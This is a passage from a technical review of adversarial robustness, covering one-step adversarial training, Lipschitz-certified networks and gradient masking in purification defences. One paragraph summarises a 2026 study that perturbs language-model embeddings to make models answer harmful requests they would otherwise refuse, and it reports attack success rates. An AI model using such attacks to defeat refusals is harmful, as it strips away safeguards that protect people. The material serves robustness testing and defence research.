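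The table gives their CIFAR-10 results against projected gradient descent with 50 steps and ten restarts. It also gives the compute each method uses relative to plain one-step training. The compute figures for the two-step and ten-step attacks come from counting passes through the network.

| Training method | Cost | Unperturbed, ε = 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 86.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
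| One step, random start | 1 | 84.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 | 89.0% | 33.0% | 1.9% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 81.9% | 48.1% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.6% | 48.1% | 27.7% |
| Two steps | 1.5 | 81.4% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| Ten steps | 5.5 | 80.7% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign with a third of the computation. It also needed less tuning, since noise of 2ε worked in nearly every setting, while GradAlign's penalty needed a different weight for each ε. Both fall short of ten-step training, by about 3 percentage points at 8/255 and 5 at 16/255. In the two-step row, training does well at 8/255 but some runs collapse at 16/255, so adding a second gradient step only delays the failure until ε is larger.

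On ImageNet, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain one-step training collapsed to 0.08% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 6/255. N-FGSM reached 17.1% and training with a random start reached 16.5%, so N-FGSM's stronger noise mattered less there.

### Where one-step training stands in 2026

Newer one-step methods nearly match multi-step training at 8/255. Pan and Yao trained every method on the same small ResNets for 100 epochs, without extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the last row from Pan's later paper, which uses the same protocol. The multi-step row uses weight averaging (a running average of the weights), as do the benchmark's one-step methods. Without it, multi-step training scores only 44.3% on CIFAR-10.

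| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| Pan | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |

LIET, which Pan and others introduced in 2025, removes label information from training. It comes within half a percentage point of multi-step training on all three datasets and takes well under half the time. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on unperturbed and perturbed images. It does well on CIFAR-10 but fails on the harder datasets.

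Pan's 2026 method combines two penalties similar to NuAT's with a safeguard. Without the safeguard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. After each epoch, the safeguard measures accuracy against a ten-step attack on held-out images. If that accuracy falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value, training resets the weights to their running average, which the collapse affects much later. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced the final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%.

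None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the safeguard collapsed, but only one triggered it. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also doesn't work for plain one-step training, because the average drifts along with the weights in that case.

The cosine between the one-step direction and a multi-step direction could give an earlier warning. Pan found that it declines for 200 to 300 batches before robustness falls, but measuring it requires a multi-step attack. Teymourian and colleagues get a similar signal with almost no extra computation by taking the cosine between the input gradient that the attack uses and the one that backpropagation produces at the perturbed image during the weight update. In their CIFAR-10 run, this cosine began to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies visibly separated.

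One-step training can match multi-step training for small networks at the usual perturbation size, ε = 8/255, with roughly half the computation or less. The benchmark tests only this size, and de Jorge and colleagues' results suggest that larger perturbations are harder for one-step methods.

### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

Even a one-step attack needs a backward pass to compute the input gradient. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and others proposed in 2019, avoids a separate pass by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation for the same batch. It needs more epochs, so in de Jorge and colleagues' comparison it took 1.6 times as much computation as plain one-step training, and it collapsed at large ε.

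Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove the backward pass from the attack altogether. They predict the input gradient g from a hidden state h, the output of an intermediate layer, using a linear formula:

g ≈ A·h + b.

A and b come from a linear regression fitted to the true gradients for a set of training inputs. The attack then runs the network only as far as the chosen layer, uses the formula to predict the gradient, and moves the input by the sign of that prediction.

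The theory behind the formula concerns infinitely wide networks, in which hidden states and input gradients jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. For such a distribution, the average gradient given the hidden state is exactly linear in h, with

A = Cov(g, h) · Cov(h, h)⁻¹ and b = mean(g) − A · mean(h).

The same A and b work for every input only if these means and covariances don't depend on the input. Ciosek and colleagues prove that they don't for a special sine-and-cosine embedding. Even then, the formula gives the average of all gradients compatible with the hidden state, which is the true gradient only if the hidden state determines the gradient. For a real network, the formula is only the best linear predictor, and a nonlinear one might do better.

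They tested the method on language models, perturbing the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) to make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The headline result is a 532% increase in successful attacks per second, from 0.65 to 4.11, for the one-step sign attack on Qwen3-4B. The attack produced perturbations about 12 times as fast, but its success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. The success rate fell more on Qwen2.5-3B, from 24.5% to 11.6%, than on Llama-2-7B, where it fell from 18.6% to 15.4%.

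Predicted gradients are much worse for multi-step attacks. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten steps with true gradients succeeded on 72.1% of prompts, compared with 18.7% for ten steps with predicted gradients. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the errors compound from step to step.

Predicted gradients work better when the attack can test the changes they suggest. Ciosek and colleagues also tried an attack that replaces one token at a time, using the gradient to propose replacements and the true loss to choose among them. On Qwen2.5-3B, this attack succeeded 50.9% of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4% with true gradients, and it produced about twice as many successes per second with predicted gradients.

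Other researchers have trained neural networks to output the perturbation itself. In 2017, Baluja and Fischer trained one network to turn an image into an adversarial example for a second network in a single forward pass. In 2018, Xiao and others added a discriminator to make the results look more realistic. These generators can represent more complicated perturbations than a linear formula, but they take longer to train.

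Both approaches suit a defender who wants to test a finished model on many inputs. In one of Ciosek and colleagues' experiments, fitting the predictor took between 160 and 260 seconds, and the faster attack made up that time after 1,280 to 2,113 inputs. They attacked fixed models, so their experiments don't show whether prediction would help in adversarial training. Each training update changes the weights, so the defender would have to refit the predictor regularly. Prediction could also reduce computation only so far, because the attack accounts for only about half the computation in one-step training. Using a perturbation of fixed size in the predicted direction could still lead to catastrophic overfitting, since training would again compute the loss at only one point along each direction.

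## Networks whose score bounds the distance

All the estimates so far work with whatever slopes the network has. A defender can instead build a network whose scores can't change faster than a known rate. One forward pass then gives a distance within which the predicted class can't change, without a search or an input gradient.

### A guaranteed distance from one forward pass

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the smallest number for which

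‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, where F(x) is the vector of class scores. With L = 1 and the l2 norm, moving the input by 0.1 moves the score vector by at most 0.1.

The logit margin is the difference between two of these scores. It falls fastest when the top score drops by some amount a and the runner-up rises by a. This change in the scores has l2 length √2·a and lowers the margin by 2a, which is √2 times its length. A perturbation δ therefore lowers the margin by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and no perturbation smaller than

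(logit margin) / (√2 · L)

can change the class. For L = 1 and a margin of 0.8, this radius is 0.8 / 1.414 ≈ 0.57. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the relationship between margins and Lipschitz constants to compute such bounds for large networks. When a single score f separates two classes, the √2 drops out and the radius is |f| / L.

The linear distance formula divides the score by the slope at the input, while this certificate divides it by L, which the slope never exceeds. Because the score cannot change faster than L, the certificate is always a lower bound on the true distance. For the score tanh(x), whose slope is at most 1, the one-step estimate at x = 3 was 101. The certificate is tanh(3) = 0.995, about a third of the true distance of 3. A successful search gives an upper bound, so the true distance lies between the two.

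*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of bound for a CIFAR-10 network. At an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the network classified 69.9% of test images correctly with a certificate and 76.1% correctly under AutoAttack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, a much wider gap. A certificate guarantees only that the classification won't change within the radius, so these figures include an image only if its classification is also correct.

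The certificate is also easy to train on. If L is fixed at 1, the certificate's weight gradient is the logit margin's weight gradient divided by a constant, so training doesn't require unrolling steps or dividing by a small slope. Fixing L prevents the network from raising its logit margin just by enlarging its weights. In the linear example, dividing w = (3, 4) by its norm gives a slope of 1 and a score of 2, which is the exact distance. Differentiating through this normalisation gives (0.16, −0.12), the correct weight gradient of the distance.

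### Why limiting every layer shrinks gradients

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound, but the bound is usually far too large to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that without a known constant, an ordinary network's margin is a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary. A ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the boundary was only about 0.07 away. On the same image, a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

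Most designs limit every layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. Standard attention layers have no finite constant, and Brau, Piras and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

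Limiting every layer creates a new source of vanishing gradients. No layer's Jacobian can lengthen the gradient during backpropagation, so a layer that shrinks it can't be offset by one that stretches it, as can happen in an ordinary network. ReLUs make the problem worse because they delete the part of the gradient that belongs to inactive units. If each ReLU layer deletes half of the gradient's squared length, 20 layers multiply its length by (√0.5)²⁰, or about 0.001.

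The early layers then hardly learn, and the certified bound also becomes looser. If the score changes a thousand times more slowly than L allows, the certified radius is about a thousandth of the true distance. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 doesn't help, because the guaranteed L grows by the same factor.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that better training can't remove this problem. Their theorem covers networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation functions, like the ReLU, act on each unit separately and never decrease. If such a network has an input gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. Such networks therefore can't represent even the absolute value function, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0.

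In their MNIST experiments, a ReLU network with a permitted L of 10 reached slopes of only about 8 on the training data. In the worst case, about a tenth of its units were active for every image, which helped preserve the gradient but meant that those units did no nonlinear processing.

### Layers that preserve the gradient

Anil and colleagues' remedy is to make the weight matrices orthogonal and replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into small groups and sorts the values in each group. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so backpropagation through it leaves the gradient's length unchanged. Sorting only reorders the values, so backpropagation through GroupSort only reorders the gradient's entries. For example, backpropagating the gradient (3, 4) through a sorted pair of units gives (3, 4) or (4, 3), both of length 5, while a ReLU layer whose second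 unit is inactive gives (3, 0), of length 3.

To test what these networks can represent, researchers trained them to fit cones with slope 1, using an objective whose best possible value is 1. With 128 input dimensions and three layers, networks with ReLUs reached 0.51, those that sorted activations in pairs reached 0.87, and those that sorted the whole layer reached 1.00. With 512 dimensions and seven layers, the ReLU network reached 0.49. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach from fully connected layers to convolutions.

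An ordinary weight update doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal. A penalty can pull the matrix back towards orthogonality, but doesn't guarantee it. Anil and colleagues instead apply an iterative correction inside each layer and differentiate through it. In its simplest form, each step changes every singular value s of the matrix (the factors by which it stretches different directions) to

s · (3 − s²) / 2.

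Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. The derivative of the last value with respect to the first is 0.024. This is another harmless vanishing product, because a fully corrected singular value is always 1, so its correct derivative is zero. The gradient still reaches the weights through the matrix's directions. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps per forward pass and increased this to 15 or more at the end of training.

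Later designs avoid the iteration. Lai and colleagues construct each orthogonal matrix directly from an unconstrained matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is the single column (3, 4), W is the reflection that reverses the direction (3, 4). Its rows are (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28), each of length 1. For convolutions, they apply the same formula at each spatial frequency of the image. They note that some iterative constructions can break the limit on L when they stop too early or become numerically unstable.

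Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal matrices and update them by rotation, so the matrices stay orthogonal apart from small approximation errors. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Their network therefore replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels.

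### Scores that equal the distance

Preserving the gradient through every layer can bring the certificate close to the true distance. The ideal score is the signed distance, which is the distance to the boundary with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Where the nearest boundary point is unique, the gradient of this score has norm 1 and lies along the straight line to that point, pointing away from it on the plus side and towards it on the minus side. The score gives the size of the smallest perturbation and the gradient gives its direction:

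nearest boundary point = x − f(x) · ∇f(x).

For example, f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 is the signed distance to a circle of radius 1. At (3, 4) the score is 4 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so the nearest boundary point is (3, 4) − 4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8).

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, use a converse of this property. If a score is smooth and has a gradient of norm 1 in a region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance in some possibly smaller region around the boundary. Only linear functions (with an added constant) are smooth with a gradient of norm 1 everywhere, so a useful network must have kinks, where its gradient is undefined.

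Kinks can make the score differ from the distance to the boundary even when the gradient has norm 1 everywhere else. Suppose the score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0.5 at x = 1.5, and then rises again, always with a slope of 1 or −1. At x = 3 the score is 2, although the boundary is 3 away. The score is still a lower bound on the distance, but at x = 1.2 the gradient points the wrong way, and the formula gives x = 2 instead of the boundary at 0.

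The unitary-gradient network consists entirely of layers that preserve the gradient's length. Image classifiers usually add channels as they go deeper, but such a layer can't have more outputs than inputs. The network instead gets extra channels by rearranging each 2-by-2 block of pixels into four channels, which changes no values. The difference between any two class scores must also have a gradient of norm 1. The last layer achieves this with orthogonal rows of length 1/√2, because the squared length of the difference between any two rows is ½ + ½ = 1. The logit margin is then the certified radius, without the division by √2.

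Brau, Rossolini and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to the ideal by dividing the certified radius by the distance that a search found. The table gives the average ratios on CIFAR-10. In the second column, the search could use only valid pixel values.

| Network | Normalised inputs | Raw inputs, valid pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
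| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unitary-gradient networks | 0.96 | 0.70–0.71 |

The first three networks also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but their certificates cover about half of the distance or less in most cases. With normalised inputs, the unitary-gradient networks are close to the ideal. The ratio is lower for raw inputs partly because the pixel limits make the search find longer perturbations, while the certificate ignores those limits.

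Because the gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, the ratio equals the average cosine of the angle between the input gradient and the straight line to the boundary point, taken along that line. A constant angle of 16 degrees would give a ratio of 0.96. The gradient should therefore be a good guide to the direction on average, though a kink can still make it a poor guide for a particular image. Someone testing the network can also attack the logit margin without the input gradient ever vanishing.

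This accuracy in the distance came with lower classification accuracy. With normalised inputs, the unitary-gradient networks classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78–79% for the other three in their original form. Enlarging the images from 32 to 256 pixels across gave the later layers more pixels to work with and raised the 72% to about 77%.

With raw images of that size, the unitary-gradient network had higher certified accuracy than the others at every radius tested, up to 0.5. The comparison probably favours it, because copying each pixel into an 8-by-8 block multiplies the l2 distance between two images by eight. The other networks lost this advantage because they first reduced the images to 32 pixels.

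### Current certified accuracy

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for two networks, BRONet (Lai et al.) and LipNeXt (Hu et al.). All radii are in the l2 norm. The third column shows whether training included extra images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
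| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest network's score guarantees a distance of at least 0.42 (108/255) for more than half of the test images. For comparison, Rony and colleagues fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with perturbations that averaged 0.15.

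ImageNet is much harder. The best LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, reaches 57.0% accuracy on unperturbed images and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0% and 22.4%.

The main alternative for networks of this size is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original work used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, and certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Smoothing's guarantee also holds only with high probability, whereas a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one forward pass.

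A Lipschitz certificate still depends on correct software. A common way to compute the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau, Piras and colleagues describe flawed code that certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many of those images had adversarial perturbations within that distance. Small errors also multiply. If each of 100 matrices stretched vectors by up to 0.1% too much, the true L could be 1.105, and a certificate that assumed 1 could overstate the radius by about 10%. LipNeXt computes in low precision, so rounding errors matter for it too.

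### Whether the limit has to cost accuracy

Critics usually object that a network with a small L can't classify well. Ordinary networks are still more accurate on unperturbed images, and those that Yan and colleagues used for comparison reached about 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that a smaller L lowers an upper limit on a network's ability to fit arbitrary labels, and a network with less of this ability can't give every image a large margin. But this doesn't establish how much accuracy a network must lose at a particular value of L.

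In principle, the limit allows any decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance to any two-class boundary has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A score that satisfies the limit could therefore make the same decisions as a perfect classifier, but a given architecture may not be able to represent that score. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with L = 1 as closely as desired, although their proof limits the weights in a different norm from the one used for l2 certificates. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives similar guarantees for networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues, these connections make even ReLUs sufficient.

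These theorems put no limit on network size and don't establish whether training will find the right weights, so the practical question is how much accuracy larger networks, more data and better losses can recover.

On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues widened the layers of a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width barely helped. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, the larger LipNeXt was more accurate on unperturbed images but had lower certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

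Extra images largely solved that problem, raising the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 percentage points. However, Brau, Piras and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% certified accuracy, so a gain of 20% would take 16 times as much data.

Better training losses help less. Ordinary cross-entropy does little to increase a margin once the answer is right. A common remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the true class's score during training, so that this score must exceed the others by more than that amount. Lai and colleagues also multiply the loss by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the true class's probability after the subtraction. This factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on images whose margins are still small. On a small CIFAR-10 network, their loss raised certified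 accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

Larger networks and more data have together reduced the gap on unperturbed images to about three percentage points on CIFAR-10, but it is still about 19 points on ImageNet. Scaling to two billion parameters also added little certified accuracy on ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt scored only half a point higher at 36/255 than an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with extra images, which reached 40.7%.

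### Why l2 certificates carry over poorly to l-infinity

A perturbation within an l-infinity limit of ε can have an l2 length of up to ε·√n, where n is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so √n is about 55, and an l2 certificate of 108/255 covers l-infinity perturbations only up to about 1.9/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would require an l2 radius of 443/255, four times the largest in the table. On larger images, the same l2 certificate covers only smaller l-infinity perturbations, because √n grows with the number of pixels.

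Part of the loss comes from the conversion, which assumes that the boundary is closest toward a corner of the l-infinity box. The BRONet that certified 42.5% of images at an l2 radius of 108/255 kept 68.8% accuracy under an l-infinity attack of 2/255, which converts to almost the same l2 radius. But an attack of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%, so at that size the network itself was vulnerable.

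A defender who needs l-infinity guarantees can measure L in that norm instead. Each score then changes by at most L times the size of the perturbation, so the margin falls by at most twice that amount and the certified radius is (logit margin) / (2L). Anil and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST. Lai and colleagues cite methods that instead track the range of values each unit can take. On CIFAR-10, these methods certified about 35% of images at a radius of 8/255, but their networks classified 49–52% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 81.6% for BRONet.

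## Defences that iterate on the input when they are used

A certificate holds against every attack within its radius, so it doesn't depend on an attack's gradients. Most defences have no certificate, so a tester has to attack them to measure their robustness, and a weak attack makes them look more robust than they are. This is a particular risk with purification, which processes each input to remove a possible perturbation before the input is classified. The processing usually takes many steps, and a gradient-based attack on the whole system has to differentiate through all of them.

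### How purifiers work

Most purifiers rely on a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like. PixelDefend (Song et al., 2018) uses a model that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in that order and changes each value to the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, it makes 3,072 choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

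Defense-GAN, from the same year, uses a generator network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. For each input, the defence adjusts those numbers by gradient descent to bring the generated image as close as possible to the input. It then classifies the generated image instead of the input.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the input to try to drown out the perturbation. A network trained to predict noise then removes it in many small steps. The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie and others introduced in 2022. A related purifier uses an energy-based model, which gives realistic images a low energy. The purifier moves the input towards lower energy and adds a little noise at each step.

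Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested diffusion purifiers with 100 denoising steps and an energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps. Every step evaluates a whole network, so 100 steps through a 50-layer network would unroll into 5,000 layers, followed by the classifier. The input gradient then contains a product of one Jacobian per step, which can vanish or explode as it can when a defender unrolls an attack.

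### A purifier that hides the boundary without moving it

A one-dimensional example shows how this can affect a test. Suppose there are only two clean images, at −1 and 1, and the classifier uses only the sign of its input. Each purification step adds (x − x³)/2 to the input x, so positive inputs converge to 1 and negative inputs to −1.

An input of 0.5 comes within about 0.000001 of 1 after five steps, and the derivative of the result with respect to the input is 0.00007. After a few more steps, 32-bit arithmetic rounds this derivative to zero. An input of 0.01 reaches only 0.53 after ten steps, and the derivative is 44. The gradient therefore vanishes for most inputs and explodes for those close to the boundary.

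The vanished derivative is correct, since a small change in the input hardly changes the result. But it doesn't help a tester find the boundary, which is only 0.5 away. The boundary was already at 0 before the defender added the purifier, so the purifier has provided no robustness. It has only made the boundary harder to find by gradient, which is gradient masking.

### Seven of nine defences

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. All nine came with evidence, but no certificate, of robustness against attackers who know the whole system. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits that the defences' designers had set.

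"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence's design can make its gradients useless. The defence may contain operations with no derivative or an incorrect one, it may be random, or it may be so deep that its gradients vanish or explode. The paper puts PixelDefend and Defense-GAN in the last group.

PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an l-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. They dismissed the possibility of attacking the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by replacing the purifier's gradient with a usable approximation, which reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

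Defense-GAN did better, but partly by accident. Some of the generator's own images are adversarial examples, and a perfect version of the defence would return them unchanged, so in principle it would have no robustness. The real defence searches by gradient descent and doesn't find the closest generated image exactly, which disrupted many of the attacks. A second attack that accounted for this succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits.

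Gradients also exploded in another defence, which randomly switches off units inside the network. The cause was division by numbers very close to zero in the backward pass, rather than depth. Once the researchers fixed this and averaged over the randomness, the defence's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 was 0%.

The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031.

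### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks with no access to the gradients succeed more often than attacks with full access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation's size still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
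- A much larger perturbation limit doesn't make attacks much more successful.

Each of these should be impossible if the gradient-based attack is working properly. For example, an iterative attack can always do at least as well as a single-step attack, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.

One of the seven defences showed the second sign in its original evaluation. It converts each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, and its designers reported 80% accuracy under their strongest attack. Perturbations made for a different network, without any information about the defence, lowered the accuracy to 67%. A better attack lowered it to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieved without the conversion.

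A defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. Single-step adversarial training can cause masking too, even in an ordinary classifier without purification. Athalye and colleagues also reject the argument that an attack can be too slow to matter, because a defence is no more robust if generating an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Why the identity approximation suits some purifiers

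The simplest substitute for a purifier's gradient is the identity approximation, in which the tester runs the real purifier but differentiates as if it had returned its input unchanged. This works well when the output moves with the input, apart from small irregularities. For example, rounding to the nearest tenth has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but over larger distances the output rises as fast as the input, so a derivative of 1 is a better guide than the true one. PixelDefend's output has to stay within a fixed distance of its input, which probably helps explain why an approximation was enough to defeat it.

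A good denoiser doesn't behave like this. Suppose that clean images vary along some direction with variance v, that the noise has variance s, and that both are Gaussian. The best estimate of the clean image then multiplies the noisy input's coordinate in that direction, measured from the average, by

v / (v + s).

With s = 0.1, the factor is 0.91 in a direction where clean images vary a lot (v = 1) and 0.01 in one where they hardly vary (v = 0.001). The identity approximation uses 1 for both, so an attack based on it can put most of its perturbation into patterns that the purifier then removes.

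Diffusion purifiers also replace fine detail at random. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) purified clean and perturbed images 100 times each. The purified images varied far more from run to run than the clean and perturbed inputs differed from each other.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared several gradients for attacking purifiers that compress and decompress an image, in *Keep It Real*. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier after ten attack steps at 8/255. The last column uses the gradient of a separate network trained to imitate the purifier. HiFiC and this version of CRDR fill in realistic detail that compression has removed.

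| Purifier | Unperturbed | Purifier's gradient | Identity | Imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

The identity approximation is nearly good enough for JPEG, but it makes the two realistic purifiers look much more robust than they are. Hyperprior's own gradient, by contrast, is useless, and replacing it with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack. Hyperprior's accuracy also barely fell when the limit doubled to 16/255, which is the fifth warning sign.

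Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, describe the identity approximation as ineffective for diffusion purifiers. Of the eleven diffusion purifiers they list, they mark nine as prone to running out of memory when a tester differentiates through them. Until recently, testers therefore often had to use a poor approximation because computing the gradient took too much memory.

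### Computing the full gradient

Du and colleagues avoid this choice with a form of checkpointing. Their method stores only the image and the random noise from each step, outside the graphics processor, and recomputes the rest one step at a time, so the graphics memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps. The storage for the images does grow, but 1,500 CIFAR-10 images take up only about 18 megabytes. In their comparison on an energy-based purifier, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. Their method completed all 1,500 steps, but took about twice as long per step.

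They then attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with gradients from several sources. Each accuracy in the table comes from averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purification runs per image.

| Source of the gradient | Unperturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Identity approximation | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| DiffAttack | 93.3% | 61.6% |
| Surrogate with fewer steps | 87.1% | 50.6% |
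| Full gradient | 93.3% | 41.8% |

DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards in time but in practice gives only an approximate gradient. DiffAttack combines approximate gradients with an additional loss on the intermediate images. The adjoint row covers 100 images and the other rows cover 510, but a gap of 50 percentage points is too large to be a sampling error.

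On a second type of diffusion purifier, accuracy was 76.5% with the identity approximation and 35.5% with the full gradient. On ImageNet, DiffPure's originally reported accuracy was 40.9% at 4/255 with a ResNet-50 classifier, but Du and colleagues measured 22% on 100 images. Xu and colleagues measured 53.2% for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so DiffPure now looks less robust than a method that needs no purifier.

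The energy-based purifier lost the most accuracy, falling from the 54.9% its designers had reported to 6.1% under the full gradient, although the two figures come from slightly different purifiers. The original used leaky ReLUs, which have no curvature except at their corners, so the Hessian in each step's Jacobian is zero and the exact derivative of the step is the identity. The full gradient of the original purifier is therefore no better than the identity approximation. Du and colleagues instead trained a version with smooth activations, on which attacks using the identity approximation left 49.8% accuracy and attacks using the full gradient left 6.1%.

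### A missing second derivative

A tester can also use an approximate gradient by mistake. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a purifier for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog". One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the image's vector towards the vector of a caption that names no class, in ten steps. It originally appeared to keep 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier purifier the paper listed.

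Each step follows a gradient, so an attack through the purifier needs second derivatives. The researchers had left a software option at its default setting, which doesn't record how the program computes a gradient, so the attack treated the gradient in each step as a constant. This keeps I in the step's Jacobian, I + aH, but drops aH, where H is the Hessian. For a vector of length 1, the Hessian of this similarity can stretch a displacement by a factor of at least 1. The step size a was 30, so the dropped term was at least 30 times as large as the one that remained.

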